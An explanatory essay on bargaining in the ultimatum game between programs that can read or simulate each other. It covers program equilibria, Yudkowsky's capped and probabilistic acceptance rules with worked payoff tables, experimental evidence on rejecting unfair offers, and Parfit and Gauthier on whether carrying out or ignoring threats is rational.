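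The same holds for splits of $10. Suppose the Proposer offers *k* dollars if it can prove that the Responder will accept them, and the Responder accepts *k* dollars if it can prove that the Proposer will offer them. Löb's theorem makes both proofs available whether *k* is 5 or 9, so someone still has to choose *k*.

### Programs that simulate each other

It may be impossible to prove much about a large neural network, but one can still run it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) explores programs that run their opponents. The obvious program of this kind for the prisoner's dilemma copies whatever its opponent does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld's program instead cooperates immediately with a small probability *ε* and runs its opponent only the rest of the time. When two of these programs play each other, one of the nested simulations eventually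 cooperates without running its opponent, and the others copy it. This resembles tit-for-tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

The method can be slow because the chain contains (1 − *ε*)/*ε* simulations on average, or 99 if *ε* is 1%. However, Oesterheld, who examined compatibility in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), told Filan that programs of this kind cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with programs that search for proofs.

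Oesterheld's programs simulate only one action of the opponent. If every program ran two simulations, each of which ran two more, the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues found a way to run several simulations and still stop. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below *ε*. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, with one or more numbers removed from the front of the sequence. This brings the simulated programs closer to the stopping point, so the process ends. In effect, the programs play a repeated game in simulation, and each can respond to the whole history.

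How much this achieves depends on whether the programs share the same sequence of random numbers. If they do, Cooper and colleagues show that any feasible payoffs that leave every player strictly above its threat point can be reached in equilibrium, which is essentially the whole folk theorem. If each program has its own private sequence, some of those equilibria disappear.

In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector takes 14 and the others get nothing. If the other two both hire lawyers, they can prevent this, and everyone gets 9. When the pirates share a random sequence, the threat of lawyers keeps all three cooperating.

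With private sequences, one pirate can use its own random numbers to defect three quarters of the time. Each of the others simulates it with different numbers, so they may not detect the defection at the same time, or when it happens. Cooper and colleagues show that the defector averages more than 10 pieces, whichever punishment the others use. They also prove that a much broader class of simulating programs has the same problem.

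They do recover the folk theorem without shared randomness for games with additively separable payoffs, where each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The prisoner's dilemma with $1 and $3 is such a game, but the ultimatum game isn't, because an offer of $5 is worth something only if the Responder accepts it. The nine equilibria in which the Proposer always offers *k* dollars don't need the theorem, though, since neither program simulates anything.

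Another example from Cooper and colleagues is closer to a Proposer reading a threshold rule. One player has $3, which she can keep or send to a second player. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and the second player either keeps it all or returns $4. They describe an equilibrium in which the second player submits a program that always returns the $4. The first player's program runs that program twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return the $4.

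Two checks are needed because, with only one, a second player that keeps everything with probability *q* averages (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) dollars, which is more than $2 when *q* is small. With two checks, it averages (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*), which is never more than $2.

Like T9, the second player's program is fixed and ignores the other program. Because it is simple, the first player can test it repeatedly without starting an endless loop, and both players end up better off than if she had kept the money. A yielding Proposer can test T9 just as easily, by running it on all nine offers, but this only moves money from one player to the other.

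So T9 is robust in this sense, because a yielding Proposer would still offer $9 if the Responder wrote its rule in a different language or added spaces to the code.

Robustness is a reason to doubt the fair-but-yielding program. Oesterheld says that researchers tend to prefer programs that respond only to an opponent's behaviour and ignore how it is written. A deliberating agent that always ends up refusing less than $9 behaves like T9, but the fair-but-yielding program offers $5 to one and $9 to the other. The capped program treats them alike. This argument is only informal, because robustness has no agreed definition. Oesterheld recalls that when he and his coauthors presented their work at a conference, a game theorist found it strange that they had not formalized robustness.

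### When each side expects the other to give way

Because there are so many equilibria, the players may aim for different ones. In an example from DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, two people have AI assistants schedule a meeting, which happens only if the assistants choose the same time slot. The first slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second person, the second slot is worth 1 and 3 respectively, and the third is worth 1 to each.

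One program insists on its owner's favourite slot but gives in if the other program's code consists only of a rule to always choose the other person's favourite. This avoids a clash with a rigid program, but it also rewards people for submitting one. If each person thinks the other is likely enough to submit this yielding program, each does best, given that belief, to submit a rigid one. The assistants then choose different slots, and the two people don't meet because both were wrong about what the other would submit.

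The same thing can happen in the bottom right cell of the table. A Responder that expects a yielding Proposer submits T9, while a Proposer that expects T5 may submit the always-$5 program, which is one of its best replies. If these two programs meet, both players get nothing.

DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest adding a renegotiation routine. Each program checks whether the two default choices would lead to an inefficient outcome, and if both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Under fairly mild assumptions, including that nobody punishes a player for being willing to renegotiate, the researchers show that players lose nothing by using such programs. Players will also be willing to renegotiate at least up to the point where each receives the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome.

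In the scheduling example, that guarantees each person a payoff of 1. In the $10 game, a player's lowest payoff in any efficient split is $1, so the same kind of guarantee would secure each player only $1 and leave the other $8 in dispute.

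## How often to meet an excessive demand

The capped program offers T9 $9 only some of the time. It does so often enough to save part of the money that always refusing would lose, but too rarely to make the demand profitable.

Let *f* be the Responder's fair share and *x* the larger amount it demands. The Proposer offers *x* with probability *p*, and the rest of the time it offers something the Responder refuses. The Responder then averages *px*. It could have had *f* by asking for *f*, so the demand costs it money whenever

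*px* < *f*, that is, *p* < *f*/*x*.

A Proposer that keeps *p* just under *f*/*x* follows the capped offer rule. If the fair share is $5, the limit for a $9 demand is 5/9, or 55.6%, which explains why Yudkowsky advises offering $9 at most 55% of the time. For a $6 demand the limit is 5/6, or 83.3%, the figure Samin (2024) gives in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. The table shows results exactly at the limit, where the Responder averages $5 whatever it demands.

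| Demand | Limit on *p* | Proposer's average | Proposer's payoff if it yields | Cost of the cap to the Proposer | Average loss to both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $6 | 83.3% | $3.33 | $4 | $0.67 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71.4% | $2.14 | $3 | $0.86 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $1.25 | $2 | $0.75 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $0.56 | $1 | $0.44 | $4.44 |

Staying slightly below the limit changes these figures by only a few cents. If the Proposer meets T9's demand 55% of the time, T9 averages $4.95 and the Proposer 55 cents. If the Proposer meets a $6 demand 83% of the time, the Responder averages $4.98 and the Proposer $3.32.

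The Proposer can meet an excessive demand more often than one might guess. In *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum*, a 2026 LessWrong discussion, one participant has the Proposer meet an $8 demand "sometimes, but rarely", though any rate below five in eight is low enough.

The cap costs the Proposer least against the harshest demand, because yielding to T9 would have earned it only $1. The Proposer recovers that cost if the cap leads enough Responders to settle for $5, which leaves the Proposer with $5. If every Responder would become T9 against a Proposer that always yielded, a 55% cap earns more than yielding when it deters just over one in ten of them (0.45/4.45).

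When the Proposer doesn't offer $9, the amount it offers makes no difference to a real T9, which refuses it anyway. The amount does matter if the Proposer may have misread the program. If the Proposer offers $9 with probability 0.55 and $5 otherwise, a Responder that looks like T9 but would accept $5 averages $7.20. Yudkowsky also mentions offering $9 half the time and $1 the other half. A real T9 then averages $4.50, and a bluffing Responder that would accept anything averages exactly $5.

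Sometimes a failure to agree leaves the players with something other than zero. If the side making the demand gets *d* when there is no deal, the condition becomes *px* + (1 − *p*)*d* < *f*, so

*p* < (*f* − *d*)/(*x* − *d*).

Samin applies the idea to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other. If one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If neither swerves, both lose 100. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, and each would then gain 2 on average. Against a driver who has already committed to going straight, the limit on the probability of swerving is 102/105, and Samin recommends swerving 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 1.85, less than the 2 from the coin toss.

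Here the driver who follows the cap averages −3.97, which is worse than the −1 from always swerving but better than never swerving, which would give −100 every time. The formula also requires knowing the other side's payoffs. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about those payoffs not to give in at all.

### The mirror rule for low offers

A Responder can protect itself in the same way. A Proposer that offers *q*, less than $5, is claiming 10 − *q* for itself. If the Responder accepts with probability just under 5/(10 − *q*), the Proposer averages just under $5. Yudkowsky's version of the rule accepts every offer of $5 or more, and accepts a lower one with probability

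*p* = (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01.

| Offer | Probability of accepting | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

For the $4 offer, Yudkowsky gives $4.98 and $3.32. These are what one gets by rounding the probability to 83% before multiplying.

The exponent in the rule gives the Proposer a reason to be fair. If it were exactly 1, the Proposer would average $5 whatever it offered. Any exponent above 1 makes the Proposer's average fall as its offer falls. Under the actual rule, that average is the probability of acceptance multiplied by 10 − *q*, which equals 5 × (5/(10 − *q*))^0.01. An exponent of 2 would cut the Proposer's average to $4.17 for a $4 offer and to $2.78 for a $1 offer, but it would also reduce the Responder's average from a $4 offer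 from $3.33 to $2.78.

A selfish Proposer that can read the Responder's program offers $5 whether the Responder uses the gradual rule or refuses everything below $5, as T5 does. The two rules lead to different results when an offer below $5 arrives anyway. Yudkowsky points out that under blanket refusal, two agents who put the fair amount at $5 and $4.99 would end up with nothing. A Responder that accepts everything gets the most out of any offer that has already arrived, but a Proposer that predicts this behavior will offer $1.

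Proposer programs can have the same two faults. The program that always offers $5 earns nothing from a Responder that insists on $6, and the program that yields gives Responders a reason to insist on $9.

The drawback of a gentle slope is that a small error in the Proposer's estimate can lead it to make a low offer. Offering $4 instead of $5 benefits the Proposer if the Responder accepts more than 83.3% of the time, and the rule accepts 83.2% of the time. A Proposer that overestimates this probability by a fifth of a percentage point will therefore offer $4. Against T5, it would do so only if its estimate were badly wrong. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a LessWrong post that recommends the gradual rule, similarly objects that the rule gives over-optimistic opponents an excuse to gamble on a low offer, while a flat refusal would not.

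Other curves also make $5 the best offer but waste more money. A commenter on Samin's post suggested accepting with a probability equal to the fraction offered. The Proposer's best offer is still $5, but the Responder accepts it only half the time, so each player averages $2.50. Someone replied that Yudkowsky's curve has the highest acceptance rates possible without becoming exploitable. Under his curve, the Responder accepts $4 with 83% probability and $1 with 55%, compared with 40% and 10% under the commenter's rule.

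A steeper curve also doesn't necessarily earn the Responder more money. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why a Responder shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the *square* of the fraction offered, to push offers up. In whole dollars, that rule does raise the Proposer's best offer, to $7. But the Responder accepts $7 only 49% of the time, so it averages $3.43, less than it would get by taking $5 every time.

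### How the rule developed

Yudkowsky first published the underlying principle, without randomness, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). The example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, mutual cooperation gives (12, 12) and mutual defection gives (8, 8).

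Now suppose the second player will cooperate in only three of the four rounds, and will defect throughout unless the first player cooperates in all four. Accepting gives (9, 14), which is better for the first player than the 8 it would get if both defected throughout. But if it accepts, others who can read its code will offer it this bargain instead of (12, 12), so Yudkowsky thinks it obvious that a rational agent should refuse.

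A player can still accept some unfair bargains. The post's principle is to accept one only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under the fair bargain. An outcome of (11, 13) fails this test because the second player would have got 12 under the fair bargain, and so gains from its skewed idea of fairness. An outcome of (10, 11) passes because the second player gets less than 12. Both players still do better than at (8, 8).

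An agent can prepare a series of such fallbacks in advance, for example (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98). Each step reduces both payoffs, the agent's more than the opponent's. Yudkowsky warns against tailoring the series to the opponent in ways that reward skewed claims about fairness.

Every fallback is wasteful because another outcome would be better for both players. Yudkowsky accepted this because Stuart Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid all such waste and remove any incentive for agents to lie about what they want.

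The idea of randomizing came from a reader, who suggested in a comment accepting (11, 13) with probability 80% and falling back on (8, 8) otherwise. The second player then averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as under the fair bargain, and the first averages 10.4. Someone replied that this was exploitable, because the first player does worse than under the fair bargain while the second doesn't. The commenter answered that one could leave the second player with slightly less, which means accepting a little under 80% of the time. The general formula gives the same limit: (12 − 8)/(13 − 8) = 4/5.

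Another reader explained why a tie is dangerous by imagining "pirates", agents that do whatever is worst for the other side when their own payoff is the same either way. A tiny penalty is enough to deter a pirate, but not an opponent willing to give up a few cents to hurt the other player. Under the 1.01 rule, an offer of $4 costs the proposer less than a cent.

Yudkowsky later put the probabilistic rule into an online novel, *planecrash*, in which children learn to divide 12 sweets. A child offered 5 accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. Samin's post and *Probabilistic Negotiation* take the rule from the novel and restate it for a division of $10.

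### When some players are softer than others

The limit of 5/9 assumes that every Proposer keeps to it. A Responder may have to choose its program before it knows which Proposer it will meet. If a share *y* of Proposers yield and the others meet a $9 demand with probability *p*, T9 averages 9*y* + 9(1 − *y*)*p*. To keep this below $5, the others need

*p* < (5 − 9*y*)/(9(1 − *y*)).

If one Proposer in ten yields, the limit falls from 55.6% to 50.6%. It falls to 40.7% if a quarter yield, 11.1% if half yield, and zero if 5/9 yield.

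Only the Proposers that hold out bear the cost of deterring T9. When half the Proposers yield, those that yield earn $1 each against T9, while each of the others earns at most 11 cents on average. If T9 disappears, both kinds of Proposer benefit. A Proposer that considers only its own earnings against T9 would therefore rather yield and leave the deterring to others.

The limit stays at 5/9 if the Responder can tell the Proposers apart and adjust its demand. It would take $9 from those that yield and accept $5 from the rest, whose cap would still work. The problem arises because T9 makes the same demand of every Proposer.

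The mirror rule has the same weakness, and Yudkowsky works through a case. Suppose most Responders accept a $3 offer 70% of the time. The Proposer keeps $7 when they accept, so it averages $4.90 and would do better to offer $5. But suppose some Responders are "doves" that accept $3 offers 90% of the time, which is worth $6.30 to the Proposer. If a fraction *d* of Responders are doves and the Proposer can't tell which, offering $3 beats offering $5 when

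4.90(1 − *d*) + 6.30*d* > 5,

that is, when *d* is more than 1/14, or about 7%.

Far fewer doves are enough to undermine the 1.01 rule. A Responder following it accepts $3 offers 71.2% of the time, which leaves the Proposer with an average of less than two cents below $5, so about one dove in 78 Responders makes offering $3 worthwhile. Yudkowsky anticipated this problem in the discussion under the 2013 post, where he said that the slope must be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't make it worthwhile to offer less. If one Responder in ten were a dove of this kind, raising the exponent to 1.09 would be enough to deter $3 offers.

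If enough Responders are soft, no curve can deter low offers. If more than 5/8 of Responders always accept $2, a Proposer that offers $2 to everyone averages more than $5, even if all the other Responders refuse. A participant in the 2026 discussion describes a similar case, in which most players accept $2 and one announces that it may reject anything below $5. What the Proposer should do then depends partly on whether it can recognize that player.

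All these limits assume that the players know the proportions. A Proposer that isn't sure how many others yield can lower its cap to be safe. Lowering it from 55% to 50% costs the Proposer only 5 cents each time it faces T9.

### Believing the dice

Both rules require a player to do something it will sometimes regret. When the dice rule out offering $9, obeying them costs the Proposer the dollar it would have kept, so it would like to roll again. If the Responder expects it to keep rolling until the dice allow a payment, then demanding $9 is worth $9, and the cap no longer deters that demand. The Responder can rule out rerolling by reading the Proposer's program only if the random numbers come from a source that the Proposer can't influence.

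*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes its author's trial of a version of the rule at work. Before an annual review, he told his boss how likely he was to stay: 100% after the highest rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after being put on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. He rolled without his boss watching, because after a bad roll he would have wanted to look for another job before saying anything.

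He had offered to publish a hash of the seed for a random number generator. Anyone could check the hash against the seed once he revealed it, but couldn't easily work out the seed from the hash. This would have stopped him from changing the seed later, but not from trying several seeds beforehand and publishing the hash of one he liked.

In some of the program games that Cooper and colleagues study, every program reads the same random sequence, which no player controls. Two players without such a source could make one. Each puts a number from 0 to 99 in its program, and the programs add the two numbers and keep the last two digits. If the players choose without seeing each other's numbers and at least one chooses at random, every result is equally likely, so the other can't bias it. The Proposer could then offer $9 whenever the result is below 55. T9 would need an extra line of code to hold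 its number.

### Second chances

Accepting a low offer on a coin flip isn't enough to deter a Proposer that can make a second offer. A commenter on Samin's post considers a Proposer that offers $1 and, if the Responder refuses, offers $5. If the Responder accepts the first offer half the time and always accepts the second, the Proposer averages $7. A reply suggests refusing every first offer from such a Proposer, explaining the rule, and randomizing only on its final offer. The commenter wasn't satisfied, because the other side may have improved its offer for an innocent reason, such as having looked for another deal and found less than it expected.

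The 2013 post also points out that selling a buyer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price doesn't penalize them if they can get the other half next door on the same terms.

T9 can exploit this too. Suppose a Responder that fails with one Proposer can approach a second, and each Proposer meets a $9 demand 55% of the time. T9 then makes a deal about 80% of the time and averages $7.18, well above the $5 that T5 gets from the first Proposer. To deter T9, each Proposer would have to meet the demand less than a third of the time, so the limit of *f*/*x* applies only when a refusal is final.

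### The number the rule takes as given

The derivation does not require *f* to be $5. A Responder that considers $8 fair can use Yudkowsky's formula with 2 in place of 5, accepting offers below $8 with probability (2/(10 − *q*))^1.01. The Proposer's best offer is then $8. This schedule of probabilities amounts to a demand for $8, and the Proposer can cap it like any other demand. One commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* suggests that the Proposer choose whatever earns it the most while leaving the Responder with less than $5 on average.

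A Proposer loses little by capping its offers against such a schedule, because the Responder designed the schedule to make low offers almost as profitable for the Proposer as higher ones. If the Proposer offers $7, the Responder accepts 66.4% of the time and averages $4.65. The Proposer averages $1.99, a penny less than it would get by offering $8. T9 is harder to resist because any offer below T9's threshold leaves both players with nothing.

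Someone still has to supply *f*. Yudkowsky suggests that $5 might be fair because it is the Shapley value, which gives each player the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the players could join. Either player alone creates nothing and the second to join adds $10, so each gets $5. The 2013 post assumes that a "magical" definition of the fair outcome is available and doesn't try to derive one. It considers how an agent should use that definition, in the hope that the answer will help show what the definition must be.

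Payoffs alone can't provide a standard for a fair split. In the 2026 discussion, a participant imagines Alice and Bob dividing apples. Bob says that each apple is worth two units to him and only one to Alice. Doubling his units wouldn't change anything he does, so an equal split of units has no definite meaning until the two agree on a scale. In the $10 game, the players can count the same dollars, though a dollar may matter more to one of them.

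Someone began the discussion by asking whether refusing offers below $5 is a threat, which other agents should then ignore. One answer was that refusing less than $5 is not a threat but refusing less than $9 is, because only the second is an attempt to get more than a fair share. Under that definition, you have to know *f* before you can tell which refusals are threats.

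## Whether to hold out against a rejecter that already exists

Suppose a Proposer knows it is facing T9, nobody can change T9's code any more, and there will be no second game. A Proposer that follows the capped offer rule still randomizes, and 45% of the time it gives up the dollar it would get by offering $9.

The Proposer's refusal can't change this T9, so any good reason to refuse must concern other Responders or how this one became T9.

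### A robot and a field

Yudkowsky recommends the cap only if the Proposer believes that someone designed the robot. He says that a natural feature of the environment is different, and that nobody should turn down a field because it yields an unfair amount of grain.

In terms of the $10 game, the field might grow $10 worth of grain from $9 worth of seed and labour. A farmer who leaves it fallow because he thinks he deserves half loses $1 a year. His refusal doesn't improve the soil, and farmers' reputation for pride doesn't reduce the number of poor fields. T9, unlike the field, may exist only because someone worked out that Proposers give in to such rules. If Proposers didn't give in, the same person might have submitted T5 and split the money evenly.

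So the question is whether the rejecter's existence depends on how Proposers respond to rejecters. Whether someone designed it is only a rough guide to this. Someone may have written T9 years ago for a game with different stakes. If so, no policy of this Proposer's could have prevented it. Seagulls that harass people on a beach until they hand over their chips aren't designed, but they learn to do this where it works. A family that won't give up its chips on the last day of its holiday gains nothing by refusing, but fewer gulls would harass people on that beach if nobody ever gave in.

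A *responsive* Responder would become a rigid rejecter only if it benefited from doing so, while a *fixed* one would be a rigid rejecter whatever Proposers did. The field is fixed. The gulls are responsive, which doesn't require them to understand game theory.

### What people do when the proposer had no choice

People in experiments make a similar distinction, though as responders. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, varied what a proposer could have offered instead of $2 out of $10. According to a review by Fehr and Schmidt (2020), 45% of responders rejected the $2 when the proposer could have split the money evenly, but only 9% did when the alternative was to offer nothing. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011), in *On the Nature of Reciprocity*, report that 18% rejected it in the same experiment when the proposer had no alternative.

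Refusing $2 might discourage such offers from proposers who could offer $5, if they expect the refusal, but it can't have that effect on proposers who have nothing better to offer. Yudkowsky therefore thinks the subjects behave suggestively like algorithms that take account of other algorithms' reasoning about them. He also says their behaviour would make no sense if people had an innate distaste for unfair outcomes.

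That second claim is too strong. If deterrence were the only motive for rejecting, nobody would have refused the $2 that the proposer was forced to offer, yet almost one in five did. In the working-paper version of their article, Falk and colleagues conclude that their data fit models in which people care about both the other side's intentions and the distribution of money, but not models with only one of these motives.

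Other experiments come closer to the poor field by letting chance make the offer. In a 1995 study by Blount, which Fehr and Schmidt describe, responders settled for substantially less when a computer had generated the offer at random, but not when a disinterested third party had chosen it. Fehr and Schmidt warn that parts of the design may have affected these results, since subjects in one treatment were deceived about who made the offers. Offerman avoided these problems in 1999 and found that subjects were 67% more likely to cut the other player's payoff after an intentional low offer than after a computer's. Some subjects in these experiments still punished a real person for a low offer that chance had made.

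Responders also consider what the proposer knew. Kagel, Kim and Moser had people bargain over 100 chips that were worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder. Responders rejected unequal money splits much more often if they knew the proposer was aware of the difference.

This evidence doesn't show that people work out whom their refusals will deter, because anger at someone who could have made a better offer would produce much the same pattern. Experimenters haven't settled which motive is at work. Festré, in *On the Nature of Fair Behaviour*, questions one family of explanations, in which a responder's concern for the proposer depends on what kind of person the proposer seems to be.

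Responders who excuse a proposer for having no choice can also be exploited. In the experiment by Falk and colleagues, the experimenter who set the limit had nothing to gain from it. An employer could impose the same limit on a negotiator solely to profit from people's willingness to accept $2 from someone who can't offer more, and the negotiator would have as little choice as the proposer in the experiment.

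### A break-even calculation

The model below shows how common responsive Responders must be before it makes sense to hold out against all rejecters. It is an original calculation, not a published result.

A Proposer will meet a Responder drawn at random and can't tell the two kinds apart. A share *s* of Responders are responsive. They predict the Proposer's policy, demand *x* dollars if that would earn them more than $5, and otherwise split the money evenly. The rest are fixed and demand *x* in any case. The Proposer chooses among three policies:

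- If it yields, every Responder demands *x*, and the Proposer gets 10 − *x*.
- If it uses the cap, the responsive ones split evenly and the fixed ones get their demand with probability 5/*x*. The Proposer averages 5*s* + (1 − *s*)(5/*x*)(10 − *x*).
- If it always refuses, it averages 5*s*.

Against a $9 demand, the cap earns the Proposer $4 more than yielding if the Responder is responsive ($5 instead of $1), and 44 cents less on average if the Responder is fixed. The gain from one responsive Responder therefore covers the losses from nine fixed ones, so the cap is better if *s* is above 10%. For a demand of *x* dollars, the cap beats yielding when *s* > (10 − *x*)/10, and total refusal beats yielding when *s* is more than twice that threshold.

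| Demand | Cap beats yielding if *s* exceeds | Total refusal beats yielding if *s* exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $6 | 40% | 80% |
| $7 | 30% | 60% |
| $8 | 20% | 40% |
| $9 | 10% | 20% |

The cap also earns more than total refusal whenever *s* is below 100%, because both policies deter the responsive Responders but only the cap earns anything from the fixed ones.

A Proposer has more reason to hold out against a harsh demand than against a mild one, because it gives up less money by refusing. If a quarter of Responders are responsive, a Proposer facing $9 demands averages $1.67 with the cap, $1.25 by always refusing and $1 by yielding. Against $6 demands, it averages $3.75 with the cap, which is less than the $4 it would get by yielding.

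These figures treat each demand separately, which slightly overstates the benefit of capping the $9 demand. If the Proposer gives in to $6 demands but caps everything higher, responsive Responders will ask for $6 instead of splitting evenly. The Proposer then gains only $3 on each of them by capping the $9 demand, and the break-even share rises from 10% to about 13%.

A more serious assumption is that a Responder who is deterred from submitting T9 still plays. Some might stay at home instead, and the Proposer would lose a dollar for each one who did. If half of the deterred Responders stay at home, *s* has to exceed about 23% before capping a $9 demand pays. If more than four in five do, capping never pays, because it brings the Proposer too few better partners.

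So the full $9 is the right offer when fewer than about one in ten of all the Responders the Proposer might have met would have tailored their demand to its policy. This is certainly the case if nobody could read or predict the policy, however cunning the writer of T9 was, or if T9 is known to predate anything its writer could have learned about Proposers. A Proposer unsure of *s* can use its average estimate, since all the payoffs in the model are linear in *s*. If it thinks *s* is equally likely to be 0% or 30%, it should act as if *s* were 15% and use the cap.

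Estimating *s* is harder when there are many Proposers. The writer of T9 may have looked at how Proposers behave in general, in which case one Proposer's policy made hardly any difference. A Proposer that considers only its own influence will then estimate *s* as near zero and yield. A logical decision theorist would also count the other Proposers who reason as it does, because their policies will change with its own. If there are many of them, *s* could be large enough to justify the cap.

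The Proposer also can't estimate *s* from the rejecters it meets. If its cap works, responsive Responders don't become T9, so every T9 it meets is fixed (mistakes aside), and it sees only the cases where holding out wasted money. If it concludes that all rejecters are fixed and begins to yield, responsive Responders will start demanding $9 again.

### Rejecters with a hidden origin

A Proposer that could recognise fixed rejecters would pay them $9 and use the cap on the others. It would average 5*s* + (1 − *s*), better than any of the three policies above. But then the writer of a responsive T9 would want to make it look fixed.

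Neither T9's code nor its behaviour shows whether someone trying to exploit the Proposer wrote it last night or it has been running unattended for decades. In both cases it contains the same single comparison and refuses the same eight offers. In the program game, the Proposer's program sees only that code, so it can't treat the two cases differently without outside evidence, such as a record of who submitted the rule and what they knew at the time.

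Suppose that such evidence exists but that a disguise fools the Proposer with probability *m*. A disguised T9 gets $9 when the disguise works and faces the cap when it doesn't. If the cap stays at 5/9, T9 averages 5 + 4*m* dollars, so even a poor disguise makes the demand profitable. To deter it, the Proposer has to lower the cap for the rejecters it does recognise. The highest cap that works is the same as when a fraction *m* of Proposers yield, and it falls to zero when *m* reaches 5/9. Beyond that point, even a cap of zero doesn't deter disguised rejecters, so the Proposer has to stop making an exception for rejecters that look natural.

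This answers a common argument for turning oneself into a rock with a price painted on it. According to that argument, nobody punishes a rock, because a rock can't learn, so an agent that makes itself enough like one will get what it demands. The refusal is aimed at the agent's earlier decision to become a rock, which depended on what it expected Proposers to do, even though that agent no longer exists. If most rocks are greedy bargainers in disguise, Proposers will come to suspect all rocks and hold out even against the natural ones, so the disguise stops working once enough agents use it. A few disguised rocks among many natural ones would still get their $9, since holding out against all of them would cost Proposers more than it saved.

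A subtler problem comes from agents that became rocks without foreseeing how Proposers would treat them. If Proposers yield to these rocks and no others, an agent that turns itself into a rock without thinking about Proposers does very well, while a more thoughtful agent gets $5. Yet a Proposer seems to lose nothing by making this exception. It earns $1 from each such rock, and it doesn't encourage anyone to become one, because an agent that took the exception into account wouldn't qualify for it.

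Agents can also exploit the exception. An agent may avoid predicting Proposers because it has a general idea that those who commit blindly get paid. Its ignorance is then a response to the exception, and a Proposer that wants to exclude such agents has to find out why they made no prediction, which is harder to check than the date on a piece of code.

Even simple agents may be responsive in this way. A Responder that can't simulate a sophisticated Proposer might still grasp that Proposers don't pay rocks, just as a gull can learn whether tourists share their food without understanding how tourists think. A Proposer that counts only the Responders able to predict it in detail will therefore underestimate *s*.

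### Parfit's island

The model shows when a *policy* of holding out earns more. It doesn't settle whether a Proposer who faces T9 and has just had a bad roll would be rational to give up the dollar.

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that acts of this kind are irrational even when they come from a disposition that was rational to acquire. He was examining the self-interest theory, which holds that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. Suppose a person says he will do something unless another person complies. Parfit calls this a threat if carrying it out would be worse for both of them, and a warning if it would be worse only for the other. A *threat-fulfiller* makes threats only when he expects to benefit, but always carries them out, however bad the result is for him.

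Parfit imagines a world where nobody can deceive anyone and everyone except a threat-fulfiller always does what is best for themselves. The threat-fulfiller could refuse to cooperate unless he got the largest share of the benefits, and the others would give it to him. This is T9 against a yielding Proposer, three decades before the Arbital page. The remedy is to become a *threat-ignorer*, who ignores threats even when doing so will be worse for him. Threatening him is pointless if the threatener can see that he is a threat-ignorer.

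A strict threat-ignorer would do badly as Proposer, though. T5 also makes a threat by Parfit's definition, because rejecting $1 leaves both players worse off. A Proposer that ignored this threat and offered T5 $1 would get nothing. The capped program avoids this by using the fair share to decide which demands to resist.

In an example called "My Slavery", two people share a desert island, and one of them becomes a threat-fulfiller with a bomb that could blow up the island. He forces the other to work for him by regularly threatening to set it off. Killing him would be no use, because the bomb will explode unless he keeps dialling a secret number. The only limit on his power is that he must leave his victim's life worth living, because otherwise the victim would have no reason to give in. The victim can free himself by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer. Parfit agrees that this is rational,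 because the victim will almost certainly gain his freedom at a small risk.

Then, by bad luck, the man with the bomb briefly forgets that his victim has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The victim ignores the threat, as he is now disposed to do, and they die. Parfit says that this refusal is irrational, since the victim knew it would be disastrous for him and better for no one. It may have been rational to acquire the disposition, and even the belief that ignoring threats is always rational, but it doesn't follow that the belief is true.

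In the $10 game, this means that submitting the capped program can be rational even though the refusals it produces are not. Holding both views causes no difficulty in a program game, because the program makes the offer and nobody has to choose again. The views conflict when a Proposer has no such program and must decide for itself after T9 appears.

### Gauthier's attempt to justify the act

The philosopher David Gauthier, who was chiefly interested in promises, disagreed with Parfit. His theory is called constrained maximisation. As Darwall (2022) summarises it, a person who can make a mutually beneficial agreement in a prisoner's dilemma should keep it, and in every other situation should maximise their own utility. People who accept this theory will often do better than straightforward maximisers, because others will make agreements with them. Gauthier concludes that the theory is correct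 as well as useful to believe.

Constrained maximisation doesn't directly apply to T9, since T9 and the Proposer have made no agreement. But Gauthier's underlying principle might apply, which is that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that it is in one's interest to have. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that every way of making this principle precise faces problems.

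At first Gauthier held that it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. He accepted that the victim on the island should therefore keep the coconut and die. By the same standard, a Proposer that adopted the cap for good reasons should stick to it even after learning that nearly all rejecters are fixed.

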